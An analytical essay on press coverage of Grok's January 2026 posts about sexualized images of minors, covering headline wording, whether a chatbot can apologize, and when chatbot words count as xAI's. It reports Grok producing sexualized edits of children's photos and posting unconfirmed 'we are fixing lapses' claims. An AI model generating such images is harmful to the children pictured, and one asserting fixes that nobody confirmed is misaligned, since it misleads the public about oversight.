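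The post about lapses is a harder case for the critics, since nobody is known to have requested it. Techdirt explains that a user requested the apology, then uses the same explanation to dismiss the reported "lapses" and "fixing".

Reporters also had more reason to wonder whether a person had written this post. It used "we", read like a customer service message, and came from an account that xAI staff had occasionally used. Those were reasons to ask xAI, and Reuters did, but it got an automatic email in reply. That made "Grok says" defensible but left "admission" unsupported. The coverage left out that nobody at xAI had confirmed the post and that Grok normally writes its replies without anyone at the company approving them.

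The critics therefore have the stronger argument about both posts. Reporters covering the apology left out the request that produced it, and those covering the lapses presented an unconfirmed post as a company statement.

### Did the wording spare the executives?

Molloy calls the headlines "a gift to tech companies" and writes that they let the people who made the decisions "completely off the hook". This is the least certain part of the argument, partly because the headlines misled in two directions. Readers who picture Grok as a remorseful individual may forget about xAI, but those who see "X Admits" think the company has confessed, which hardly protects it. Turkheimer thought the words were xAI's and blamed xAI for them.

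Officials were not distracted either. By January 3, as Fatimah reports, French ministers had referred X to prosecutors and regulators, and India had given the company 72 hours to report on what it was doing. Officials had reasons and legal powers that ordinary readers lack, so their reaction is weak evidence of the effect on the public.

Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described an art-making AI system as either a tool or an agent. The wording changed how human-like people thought the system was, which affected how they divided responsibility among those involved. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, found that people who perceived more of a mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for a moral wrong.

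These results make Molloy's concern plausible, but neither study tested headlines about a chatbot's apology. Someone can also blame Grok more without blaming Musk any less, and the criticism of the headlines depends on readers blaming Musk less. Researchers could test this directly by giving readers the same story under either "Grok apologizes" or "xAI silent after user has Grok write apology", then asking how responsible they hold xAI and whether they think it has apologized. The question about the apology would matter even if the headline did not change how much readers blamed xAI, because a reader who thinks xAI has already apologized has less reason to demand an answer from it.

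### What newsrooms advise

In 2023, more than two years before these stories, the Associated Press (AP) added guidance on artificial intelligence to its stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow. Under the guidance, which Meir describes in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, journalists should avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems, and should not quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking the claims.

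A more useful rule for the Grok posts comes from the Associated Press's instructions to its staff, also from 2023, which say journalists must treat any output from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material" and apply their usual standards for sources. AP wrote this mainly for reporters who use such tools, but it applies equally to a chatbot's public posts. An editor who treated "we've identified lapses" as unvetted would have asked who "we" were and what basis Grok had for the claim.

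AP has kept updating its advice. *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding" as new entries in the 2026 stylebook, but none of these covers quoting a chatbot about its developer. In July, MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reported that AP lets its journalists use AI for tasks such as early research and translation, but requires a journalist to review all the output.

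In September, the AP Stylebook met resistance when it reminded journalists not to anthropomorphize AI. *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown Because the Associated Press Stylebook Clarifies* (Landymore, 2026) describes an angry reaction from AI enthusiasts. *Можно ли говорить, что ИИ «думает» и «понимает»?* ("Can one say that AI 'thinks' and 'understands'?"; Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that specialists found the advice too categorical.

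Reporters covering Grok's posts didn't need to settle that dispute about whether AI systems can think. Changing the verb would not have kept their headlines from misleading readers. "Grok generates admission of safeguard lapses" avoids treating Grok as a person but still suggests that xAI has admitted something. "Grok apologizes after user requests apology; xAI silent" uses a human verb but would mislead very few people.

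In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie give advice that helps with both problems. They recommend describing systems by what people build them or use them to do, and assigning agency to the people. A sentence about the apology would then start with the user: "An X user had Grok generate an apology." A reporter who writes this way can't leave out the request. Bender and Inie concede that such phrasing can be clunky and longer.

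Not everyone who objects to describing AI in human terms shares Molloy's concern about stories that make Grok look contrite. Davis argues in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in the trade magazine Editor & Publisher, that such language can exaggerate the threat from AI, so a story that made Grok look sinister would worry Davis.

Academic writers follow a different convention. *AI references*, part of the American Psychological Association's style guide, gives the company that developed an AI tool as the author in a reference, so a paper citing Grok would list xAI. This names the company, but a reference list is meant to identify a tool. Reporters who used the same convention for the apology would have told readers that xAI had apologized.

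The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) found that professional organizations had issued no consistent standards on how to cover generative AI, leaving reporters to work out their own. It also cites a study of The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which found that their coverage of AI tools was more positive when only developers or vendors discussed the tools. The short copy of Reuters' first story quoted only Grok, the developer's own product.

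### A headline and opening that give the missing facts

Molloy suggests two headlines, "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" and one in which Musk's company refuses to comment. Both rightly put the company first. But "responds" is a problem because xAI emailed the same reply to every press inquiry, whatever its subject. Both headlines also omit Grok's posts, so readers who had already seen the posts would not learn who wrote them.

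Reuters' first story could have had this headline, which is no longer than the original:

> xAI yet to explain sexualized images of minors; chatbot's reply to user cites "lapses"

The opening sentence could then have read:

> The chatbot Grok generated a post on Friday about "lapses in safeguards" in reply to an X user who had reported sexualized images of children. Its developer, xAI, has not said whether the post is accurate and answered Reuters only with an automatic email.

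That is nine words longer than Reuters' opening sentence, but it identifies the speaker as a program, includes the user's part in the exchange, and mentions xAI's silence early enough that an editor is unlikely to cut it. Reporters can put the promise of urgent fixes in the second sentence and note that nobody at xAI had confirmed it.

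## Can a chatbot apologize?

Critics of the headlines also claimed that Grok cannot apologize, because it is not aware of anything. They were probably right that its January 1 letter was not a real apology, but lack of awareness is a weak reason to think so. A better reason is that people who apologize commit themselves to acting differently, and Grok could not commit itself to anything or, as far as anyone knows, make commitments for xAI.

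Only the letter is at issue here. Friday's reply about "lapses in safeguards", as the press quoted it, contained no apology.

### Apologizing as an act

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use some sentences to perform actions rather than describe them. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" makes a bet by saying so. Likewise, someone who says "I apologize" in the right circumstances has apologized. Austin called such utterances performatives. They don't need a special verb (a bare "go" can be an order), so Grok's "I'm sorry" could in principle function as "I apologize" does.

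A performative can fail in two ways. In a misfire, the act does not happen. If a passer-by smashes a bottle against a new ship and announces a name, the ship still has no name, because nobody had authorized that person to name it. In what Austin calls an abuse, the act happens, but the speaker is insincere or doesn't follow through. A man who promises something without meaning to do it has still promised. Otherwise, Austin argued, dishonest people could escape their promises by saying they had never meant them.

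In J. L. Austin's terms, an apology without regret is an "abuse", which means it is insincere but still an apology. If Grok felt nothing when it wrote "I deeply regret", that alone would not make its apology void. Critics who say that Grok did not apologize at all need to show a "misfire", a flaw that prevents the words from counting as an apology.

Austin's examples suggest three ways Grok's apology might have failed. Grok might be the wrong kind of thing to apologize, as a horse is the wrong kind of thing to appoint as consul. It might have offered something that was not its to offer, like a man who says "I give" about somebody else's property. Or the letter might have been a performance. Austin set aside lines that an actor speaks on stage or a poet puts in a poem, and a request to "write a heartfelt apology note" is a request for a piece of writing. The Jar Jar Binks version was plainly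 a performance. The original is less clearly one, because Grok posted it under its own name about an image it had published.

### The parts of an apology

The philosopher Nick Smith analyzed in detail what goes into an apology in his 2008 book *I Was Wrong*. As he explains in *Just Apologies* (2013), he prefers to ask how much an apology achieves rather than whether something "is or is not" one. For example, he asks whether the offender describes the wrong specifically, accepts blame instead of merely expressing sympathy, and provides redress. The table compares Grok's letter with the main parts of what Smith calls a categorical apology, the most significant kind.

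| Part | What Grok wrote | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of the wrong | The date, "two young girls", their estimated ages, "sexualized attire" | Mostly there, but for one image only, and Grok had made others |
| Acceptance of blame | "I generated and shared" the image "based on a user's prompt"; "a failure in safeguards" | Partly there, but the wording also points to the user and to a fault that belongs to nobody |
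| Regret | "I deeply regret"; "I'm sorry for any harm caused" | There in words, though "any" leaves open whether anyone was harmed |
| A commitment not to repeat it | "xAI is reviewing to prevent future issues" | Missing, since this describes other people's work and promises nothing |
| Redress | Nothing | Missing |

Grok did best on the account of the wrong and worst on the parts that require some power over what happens next.

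The letter falls short in other ways too. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) lists twelve features that Smith gives for a categorical apology. Such an apology reaches the victim, but Grok addressed the "Community", not the girls or their parents. It also identifies the moral principle at stake. Grok mentioned "ethical standards" without stating the principle that nobody should make sexual pictures of children.

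A low score on Smith's list doesn't settle whether Grok apologized, because the list describes an ideal and many human apologies omit several parts of it. Magnus and colleagues acknowledge this, so they argue separately for the stronger claim that chatbots cannot apologize.

### The argument that Grok cannot apologize

In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, Molloy writes that Grok "is not a sentient entity capable of speech acts, blame assignment, or remorse". Put together with the fuller case that Magnus and colleagues make about chatbots in general, the argument runs as follows:

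1. Only an agent that is responsible for a wrong, has the standing to accept blame for it, and regrets it can apologize for it.
2. Grok is not such an agent.
3. So Grok's letter only resembles an apology.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is too strong. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hate speech, and Microsoft apologized. A corporation has no feelings, yet it would be odd to say that Microsoft failed to apologize. Smith accepts that apologies from corporations and governments can be "profoundly significant", although he warns that individual wrongdoers can hide behind them.

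No doubt some people at Microsoft felt regret, but the apology would still have been Microsoft's if an indifferent lawyer had drafted it and an indifferent executive had approved it. Many philosophers are stricter about apologies between individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that an authentic apology involves regret, remorse, responsibility and an intention not to reoffend. If that standard applies to everyone, companies never authentically apologize either, and Grok's lack of remorse doesn't distinguish its letter from one by xAI.

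A company can make an apology its own even if a machine chose the words. Press officers often write apologies for executives, and the draft becomes the executive's apology once the executive signs it. Someone at xAI could have adopted Grok's letter in the same way, for example by reposting it with "we stand by this", but the press found nobody at xAI who had.

Without the requirement of regret, the first premise still demands a responsible party with the standing to accept blame. Is Grok one?

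### Can a language model perform speech acts?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models can perform speech acts. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) cites Reto Gubelmann, who argues that models cannot do so for now, and Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, who examine whether models might be able to perform one kind, assertion. Williams and Bayne think the models behind advanced chatbots likely have states that are "at least somewhat belief-like". Magnus and colleagues doubt this, and argue that even if Williams and Bayne were right, an apology would be harder for a chatbot than an assertion.

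One of their reasons is that an apology requires beliefs about oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text was full of people writing "I", and repeating other people's first-person sentences doesn't give anyone beliefs about themselves. A woman who hears someone else say "I am angry" doesn't conclude that she is angry. This shows that copying is not enough, but a trained model may do more than copy. Experiments on introspection have found limited, disputed signs that models can detect their own internal states, so this part of the argument is unsettled.

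Another reason is that moral agents make plans and maintain relationships, whereas many chatbots forget a user once the chat window closes. That was a fair description of many products, but a chatbot's memory depends on how a company sets up its software. Magnus and colleagues note that some versions already remember earlier conversations. They add that doing better after apologizing would not mean a chatbot had had a change of heart.

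Magnus and colleagues' most convincing point is that chatbots apologize whether or not they have done anything wrong, as ChatGPT did in AI Weirdness's giraffe example. When they began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining about an earlier answer that had supposedly cost them $130, it replied that it was "really sorry to hear that". A person who apologized to everyone who complained might be polite, but the apologies would not express any judgment about right and wrong. Grok went further in January, when a user asked it to write a refusal to apologize for the same image and it did.

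Perhaps people could treat a chatbot's apology as a useful fiction. The philosopher Fintan Mallory has proposed something like this for chatbots' statements. Magnus and colleagues compare it to using Orion's belt to direct someone to a star, which works even if nobody believes there is a hunter in the sky. Similarly, a user can pretend that a chatbot is asserting something about the world and then check whether it is true.

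Magnus and colleagues argue that pretending a chatbot has apologized has no comparable use, because the user gets only imagined remorse. They allow that this could change if a chatbot apologized more profusely for worse mistakes and refused to apologize when it had done nothing wrong, since users could then learn something about what had happened from its apologies. Grok's apologies were not nearly that reliable a guide to what had happened.

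In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) writes that someone who makes a statement or a promise takes on a commitment, and the listener becomes entitled to hold them to it. When a chatbot produces the words, there may be nobody to hold to them, which Löhr calls a "speech act responsibility gap". He argues that people must either accept that such gaps exist or deny that chatbots' output is real speech, which leaves them without a way to describe it. He prefers to accept the gaps. Under either option, Grok's letter leaves the girls in the picture with nobody who has to answer for it.

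### Feelings and commitments

IBTimes UK quotes an X user who told Grok that apologizing was easy for "a non-sentient piece of code that can't meaningfully face consequences". The user is complaining both that Grok feels nothing and that neither Grok nor anyone else faces consequences for what it writes. People usually make these complaints together, but either could be true without the other.

Even if a future science of consciousness proved that Grok felt remorse and its letter was sincere, the letter would not have deleted a picture or changed a filter, and the next user could still have obtained the defiant version. A letter from an xAI executive who felt no remorse would have been useful to the families if it had promised to block edits to photographs of children, remove the existing images and compensate the families, who could have complained if xAI broke its word.

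If the status of machine minds is left open, the argument against Grok's apology has to rest on commitments. Molloy's conclusion about the letter still holds, but it no longer depends on her claim that Grok isn't sentient.

Grok's inability to provide a remedy can't be what rules out an apology, since a prisoner with no money can apologize to a victim without being able to pay for the damage. But the prisoner can still promise not to do it again, and then try to keep his word. Grok could not do even that. xAI's staff decide its instructions and filters, each reply comes from a new run of the program, and a differently worded request can reverse whatever the last reply promised. In Austin's terms, Grok was like a man who gives away somebody else's property, because only xAI could promise reform.

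This reason applies to Grok as xAI had set it up, not to every chatbot. A shop could let its chatbot refund customers and prevent a faulty order from recurring, and could honor whatever the chatbot agreed to. "I'm sorry, I've refunded you" would then accomplish most of what it does when typed by a tired employee who feels no remorse. Someone who thinks remorse is essential to an apology would still object, but would have to object to the employee's apology too.

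### How people receive apologies from machines

People respond to apologetic words, whatever philosophers conclude. Smith describes a 2009 experiment on customers with a grievance against a company. Of those who received an electronic apology from people whose job was to apologize, 45% withdrew their complaints, compared with 23% of those offered cash.

People judge an apology more harshly when they think a machine wrote it. *How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* reports an experiment in which 464 participants read a company's apology for a crisis. Some were told that a person wrote it, some that an AI did, and the rest were a control group. Those who thought an AI wrote it found the apology less sincere and felt more negative emotions than those who thought a person did. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*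 describes a similar result for empathy. In nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants, people valued the same empathic response more when they believed it came from a human, and some were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply.

These results suggest that readers who knew how Grok works would have given its letter less weight. Headlines such as "Grok apologizes" at least identified the author as a chatbot. Readers who thought, as IBTimes UK reported in another story, that xAI's staff had written the letter had no such reason to give it less weight.

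The wording of an apology also matters. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a fictional user, Alice. It suggested nursing or teaching to her because she was a woman, invented a research paper, or got the time of a booking wrong. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. One type was a bare "I'm sorry", another explained the cause of the mistake, and a third focused on how it might have affected Alice.

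They generally preferred the explanation, but they favored the empathic version when the error was biased career advice and had no clear preference when it was an invented paper. Grok's letter combined elements of both versions by giving a cause ("a failure in safeguards") and expressing regret.

Participants liked some apologies better than others without thinking the chatbot was to blame. On a seven-point scale, they rated chatbots' control over and responsibility for their actions at only 2.5 on average. In their written comments, about 31% pointed to the people who make or use the chatbot. The study is a limited guide to Grok's letter, though. Every participant saw an apology, so Ashktorab and colleagues could not measure whether apologizing was better than saying nothing. The chatbot also always corrected its mistake straight afterwards.

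A chatbot that blames itself may regain a little trust. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors* tested this in an experiment with about 500 people. An AI doctor that blamed itself for a failure scored 3.99 for restored trust, against 3.77 when it blamed something external. That difference accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. Making the AI doctor more human-like had a slightly larger effect, with a score of 4.03 against 3.72 for the less human-like version.

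*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports that when a social chatbot corrected its own error, participants saw the correction as a sign of honesty, as they would with a person. When a web page or another chatbot supplied the correction, participants learned that the first chatbot had been wrong but saw no evidence that it had changed. Even after a self-correction, some participants trusted the chatbot less than they had before the error.

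That inference is reasonable only if a chatbot that admits a mistake is likely to behave better afterwards. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tested something close to this by having AI agents play games in which they could cooperate, apologize and send each other compensation. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often went along with renewed cooperation, but across all the models, neither compensation nor cooperative language reliably accompanied it. In one trial, two agents running on a Mistral model sent each other the same sentence, "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation."

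Participants in these experiments mostly judged small failures by a chatbot talking to them or to an imaginary user. None of the experiments involved sexual images, children or a public letter about harm to someone else. Someone whose picture Grok had altered might react much more angrily to its apology, or might not care about it at all.

### What an apology from xAI could have given the people pictured

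Szanton et al. (2025) cite research linking apologies to restored trust, reconciliation and forgiveness. Smith told Texas Standard that people who have been wronged want to know the offender won't wrong them again, and also feel the offender deserves to suffer somewhat. Bennett (2022), in *What Goes On When We Apologize*, argues that giving and demanding apologies rests on a belief that an apology changes the moral situation by giving the injured person new reasons to treat the wrongdoer differently.

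xAI could have supplied such reasons. It controlled the image tool, so it could have promised credibly to block certain edits. It could have said who decided to open the tool to everyone and what checks they had skipped. And it could have written to the people affected instead of a "Community", while arranging with X to remove the pictures and giving them the name of an employee to contact if copies reappeared.

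An apology from xAI would also have carried legal risk. Smith writes that a full apology can amount to "legal suicide" in a lawsuit, because it admits guilt. That risk gives companies a reason to stay silent, but it also makes an admission more believable when one comes. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* notes that apologies take little effort and are easy to fake, and that people find them more sincere when they come with compensation. xAI did not even have to decide to send Grok's letter.

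A half-hearted letter from xAI might have done little good. Smith cites an experiment by the legal scholar Jennifer Robbennolt in which participants considered a settlement offer after an injury. With no apology, 52% were inclined to accept. A full apology that took responsibility raised this to 73%, but a partial apology lowered it to 35% and left many more people unsure. "Sorry for any harm caused" could easily have had the same effect coming from xAI, which went on to blame its users.

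Molloy reports that Samantha Smith, a survivor of childhood sexual abuse, tested Grok with a photograph from her First Holy Communion and found that it would alter even that. Grok's letter contained nothing for her. Jane Doe got a personal apology from Grok, but it did not help get her picture taken down. A short message from xAI confirming that the picture was gone would have been more useful to her, even if whoever sent it felt nothing. If the picture had come back, she would have known whom to hold responsible.

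## When do words from a company's chatbot count as the company's words?

Words count as a company's own when someone with authority to speak for it wrote or approved them, or when the company gave the speaker the job of stating its position. xAI's July 2025 apology for Grok's antisemitic posts meets that standard, but the January 2026 replies from the same account do not. xAI may still be responsible for those replies, just as a dog's owner may owe compensation to someone the dog bites.

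### Three roles behind one speaker

In ordinary conversation, the person talking has also chosen the words and stands behind them. In *Footing* (1979), the sociologist Erving Goffman separated these roles into the animator, who produces the words, the author, who chooses them and the sentiments they express, and the principal, whose position they state. When an interpreter translates a speech that an aide wrote for a president, the interpreter is the animator, the aide is the author and the president is the principal.

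Listeners keep track of these roles without being taught to. *Interactive Footing* (2007) analyzes a conversation in which Ann repeats a remark her husband, Don, made. Ann says the words, but she holds Don accountable for them as their author.

In the January apology, the software behind the @grok account was the animator. A user and the model shared the authorship, since the user set the sentiment by asking for a heartfelt apology and the model generated the words. In Friday's reply about "lapses in safeguards", both the sentiment and the words seem to have come from the model.

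The principal is harder to identify. The "we" in Friday's post implies that it is xAI, but anyone can write "we at xAI are sorry" without making it xAI's position. The words express the company's position only if the company has done something to connect itself to them.

### What makes a spokesperson's words the company's

In March 2017, a spokesman for Barack Obama denied that Obama or any White House official under him had ordered surveillance of a US citizen. A reporter wrote that Obama had asserted this through the spokesman. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, uses the case to explain how one party can assert something through another. He gives two requirements:

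1. The principal has authorized the speaker, which means giving the speaker the power to speak on its behalf.
2. The audience understands how spokespersons work and knows that the principal has authorized this one.

If both conditions hold, the words commit the principal much as if it had spoken for itself. The spokesperson doesn't have to believe them. Ludwig considers a company's statement sincere if its members are jointly committed to acting on it, whatever they privately think.

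Spokespersons also improvise, so the fact that nobody at xAI chose Grok's words doesn't settle whether they count as xAI's. In 2015, a US State Department spokeswoman, Marie Harf, answered a question about defeating the Islamic State with "I think there's a few stages here". On Ludwig's account, the Obama administration thereby said that it had a plan in stages, but said nothing about what Harf thought. A principal can disavow anything that goes beyond its instructions, and any detail it never specifically intended. When President Trump's press secretary Sean Spicer claimed in 2017 that Hitler had not used chemical weapons, people did not treat the administration as committed to that claim.

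Jennifer Lackey (2017), in *Group assertion*, allows spokespersons more independence. In her example, the tobacco company Philip Morris tells a spokesperson that its official view is that smoking is safe, no matter what. Someone at a press conference asks about a disease that nobody at the company has ever heard of, and the spokesperson answers that smoking doesn't cause it. Lackey concludes that Philip Morris has asserted this. For a group to assert something through a spokesperson, she requires three things:

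1. The spokesperson reasonably intends to convey the claim.
2. The spokesperson has authority to speak for the group on that subject.
3. The spokesperson is using that authority, and so is speaking as the group's representative.

If the same spokesperson said that the company's favorite film was *Citizen Kane*, Philip Morris would not be asserting that, because his job is to speak for the company only about the safety of smoking. The company also would not be asserting anything if he confided to his wife on vacation that it had ignored evidence.

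The two philosophers disagree about the audience's part in making someone a spokesperson. Lackey imagines a police chief who appoints a woman, Jane, as spokesperson in a town so sexist that nobody accepts her in the role, and thinks Jane speaks for the department anyway. Ludwig replies that Jane does have the role, but only because a much larger community upholds the legal system under which the chief appointed her. On both views, an audience cannot create a spokesperson merely by believing in one, so Grok did not become xAI's spokesperson just because readers thought it was, no matter how many did.

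In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia rejects the usual division of group statements into those that members make together and those that a spokesperson makes for them. Under that division, the @grok posts could only be the second kind.

### When the spokesperson is a machine

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, asked who is speaking when a program turns data into sentences. One of his examples was Google Maps, which could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one had ever considered. He concluded that the program itself supplies the content of such directions, because nobody could trace them to a particular engineer.

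But Nickel thought it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for a statement or a promise, so he divided the speaker's role in two. The machine provides the content and form, while ultimate responsibility lies with a person, a company, or nobody.

Nickel's model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy whole wheat flour. Lisa chooses the brand and does the talking, but anyone who wants to know why she bought flour should ask Bart. A machine's words are a company's in this way only if law or convention assigns them to the company, as everyone assigns Lisa's purchase to Bart. Nickel foresaw that companies might try to escape such arrangements. He imagined a company whose software sold airline tickets at out-of-date prices, and that then argued the sales did not reflect its intentions.

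Bart gave Lisa an errand, whereas a general-purpose chatbot answers anyone about almost anything. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that a typical conversation with such a chatbot has no clear principal. They contrast this with a case from the philosophers Green and Michel, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department has endorsed the system's output in advance, so a driver who gets a fine knows it comes from the department. A company could endorse its chatbot's statements in the same way. X does nearly the opposite on its help page, which warns that Grok may be confidently wrong.

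Williams and Bayne add a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion* (2025). Some proxies only pass on a message, like a person reading from a script. Others interpret their principal, and so make their own claims about what the principal thinks. The January posts fit neither description. As far as anyone knows, xAI had given Grok no message to pass on, and Grok could not interpret the staff's views because it had no access to their discussions.

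Butlin and Viebahn say a chatbot can make claims of its own only if its output has the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can sanction it for getting things wrong. They think some chatbots may meet the first requirement but that none meets the second, because a system without interests has nothing to lose. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report errors, which improves the readings but doesn't punish the thermometer.

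Williams and Bayne call chatbots "proto-assertors", which fall between speakers who can make statements and things that can't. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She has some of the abilities needed to make a statement, but perhaps not all of them. They think chatbots likewise have partial versions of these abilities.

This dispute matters less for xAI than it might seem. If Grok can assert things, it asserted that xAI was fixing the lapses, and if it can't, perhaps nobody did. In either case, xAI itself asserted this only if it had made Grok its proxy.

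### Five messages put to the test

xAI's apology of July 12, 2025 is the clearest company statement of the five. Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, reports that it appeared as a series of posts on @grok, beginning "First off, we deeply apologize". xAI wrote that the faulty update had been active for 16 hours, quoted the instructions it blamed, and announced that it had removed the code responsible. These are details that people with access to its systems would know. Gold and AFP's *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts* (2025) both attribute the words to the company. Neither names a writer, but a company statement doesn't need one, and neither reports anyone at xAI disowning it.

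The account had posted a shorter statement on the night of Tuesday, July 8, which began "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Referring to Grok in the third person suggests a human writer, although a model can write about itself that way too. The timing is better evidence. Grok appeared to have stopped giving text answers in public by that afternoon, so the post probably came from staff. xAI probably authorized it, but readers had to infer that from the wording and the timing, so the post only partly meets Ludwig's second requirement.

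The third message is the notice that followed the restrictions of January 8, 2026. According to *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC*, the account began answering some requests by saying that image generation and editing were "currently limited to paying subscribers" and linking to a page for buying a subscription. Software posted the notice, but apparently from a template whose wording a person had chosen in advance. Williams and Bayne distinguish canned messages of this kind, such as a recorded "Please mind the gap", from text that a model generates.

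Because a person wrote the notice, its mistakes are the company's. Taken literally, it was too broad, since people who paid nothing could still make images in Grok's separate app. The company could be xAI, X Corp. or both, because the link led to a page selling subscriptions to X.

"Legacy Media Lies" is canned text too. xAI used it to tell reporters that the established press lies. But the email was automatic, so it doesn't count as a denial about the images under Lackey's first condition, that the speaker intends to convey the claim. Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, criticizes Lackey for not separating what a group states from what it merely implies, and counts only what the group explicitly presents as true. The email contains no denial by that stricter standard either.

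The generated replies of January fail Ludwig's first requirement, because nobody has reported that xAI authorized Grok to speak for it. The best case for counting them as xAI's words comes from Lackey's account, since she thinks a group can grant authority simply by not objecting. In her example, protesters gather outside a dean's office, and one of them, Mary, tells the media what "we" object to. On the first day, Mary is only giving her own view of what the group believes. If the protesters keep meeting and nobody objects to her statements, she comes to speak for them. By January, Grok had been writing about xAI in public for months, and xAI had mostly allowed it.

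But xAI had occasionally spoken up about Grok. In July 2025 it had treated Grok's tendency to search for the company's opinion as a fault to correct, and in August Musk had written that Grok didn't know why X had suspended it. Also, Mary's fellow protesters can hear what she tells the media, but nobody at xAI could have read everything Grok wrote.

Treating Grok as a spokesperson raises a further problem. Lackey holds that when an authorized spokesperson blunders through incompetence, the words still count as the group's until the group retracts them. If Grok had been xAI's spokesperson, then on January 2 xAI would have both admitted and denied the same failure, and it is more plausible that xAI did neither.

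| Message | Who chose the words | Ludwig: did xAI authorize it, and could readers know? | Lackey: did the speaker have authority on the subject? | Nickel: what did the machine contribute? | Did the company say it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, July 12, 2025 | People at xAI | Yes, and the text made it fairly clear | Yes | Nothing, it was only a medium | Yes |
| "We are aware", July 8, 2025 | Probably people at xAI | Probably, but readers had to infer it | Probably | Probably nothing | Probably |
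| Notice about paying subscribers, from January 8, 2026 | Apparently a person, in advance | Yes, and it read like a standard notice | Yes | Delivery only | Yes, though "the company" may be X Corp. |
| "Legacy Media Lies" | A person at xAI, in advance | Yes, and it came in reply to press inquiries | Yes | Delivery only | Yes, but it was not a denial about the images |
| Generated replies, January 2026 | The model, with a user choosing the sentiment of the apology | No known authorization | Only if xAI's silence conferred it, which is doubtful | Content and form | No |

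### Why the January posts looked official

Someone who remembered the account's July post had good reason to take Friday's reply for a company statement. The July post began "We are aware" and said xAI was "actively working" to remove what Grok had written. The model's January reply came from the same account, also used "we", and announced repairs.

Readers have to work out which group "we" refers to, and on Grok's account the sensible answer was xAI. That answer was right in July but wrong in January.

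xAI had another account it could have used for its statements. When X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, announced her departure on July 9, 2025, she tagged it as @xai in the post that NPR quotes. If xAI had kept its own statements there and left @grok to the model, "we" on @grok would have had no history of meaning the company. A spokesperson's audience needs to know who has authority to speak, and xAI had made that harder to know.

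The shared account may have influenced Grok as well as its readers. The July 8 statement promised to remove "the inappropriate posts" and announced action "to ban hate speech", and Grok used nearly the same words to explain its August suspension. Grok may have found the July statement in a search and reused the company's words about one incident to explain another, though the phrases are common enough that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

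### Can xAI be answerable for words it never said?

When a company asserts something, it commits itself to the statement being true. It lies if it knows the statement is false, and it breaks its word if it makes a promise and doesn't keep it. A company can also be responsible for a statement even if it didn't assert it, and then it owes people something, such as a correction, an explanation or help for anyone who relied on the statement. Nobody at xAI wrote Friday's reply, so xAI did not lie in it even if no one was fixing anything, but it could still have owed readers a correction.

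The case for holding xAI responsible begins with its decision to publish a model's answers under its product's name without reading them first. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies a platform's own AI answering in public as deployed by the platform. Under that rule, xAI was running Grok, which is a good reason to hold the company responsible when Grok misleads people, but the rule doesn't determine who made the statement.

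xAI also had every opportunity to learn what Grok had written, since reporters around the world were asking about the posts. Ludwig suggests that in many contexts, a principal who clearly knows what a spokesperson has said, and doesn't disavow it, has endorsed it. Grok was not xAI's spokesperson, so silence did not turn its replies into xAI's assertions. But part of the reasoning carries over. xAI knew whether it was fixing the lapses, its readers didn't, and it could have told them in one sentence.

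The subscription notice makes xAI's inaction harder to excuse. From January 8, the account answered one type of request with fixed text. xAI could have tried something similar for questions about its safeguards, such as a reply stating that Grok doesn't speak for the company and linking to someone who does. Software would recognize these questions less reliably than requests for pictures, but catching even some of them would have helped.

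One objection is that Grok writes so many replies that the company's silence about any one of them usually means nothing. This is true of almost everything Grok writes, but the objection is weak for a post that has been in the news for days. A sensible rule would hold a company more responsible for a particular claim the more likely it is that the company knows about it.

Users could also abuse the rule by having Grok write a confession and then demanding that xAI live up to it. This is a strong reason not to hold xAI to promises in a letter that a user requested, but it doesn't rule out expecting xAI to disown the letter once millions of people had seen it. It is also a weaker objection to applying the rule to Friday's reply, since no user is known to have asked for an admission.

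Löhr argues that a company is responsible for its chatbot but not for many of the particular things the chatbot says. He imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from its owner. He thinks the owner should complain to Amazon if Alexa orders socks instead of chocolate, and that Amazon should apologize if Alexa makes racist remarks. But if Alexa wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, he thinks holding Amazon responsible would be inappropriate, since Amazon sold a device that has to make mistakes to learn.

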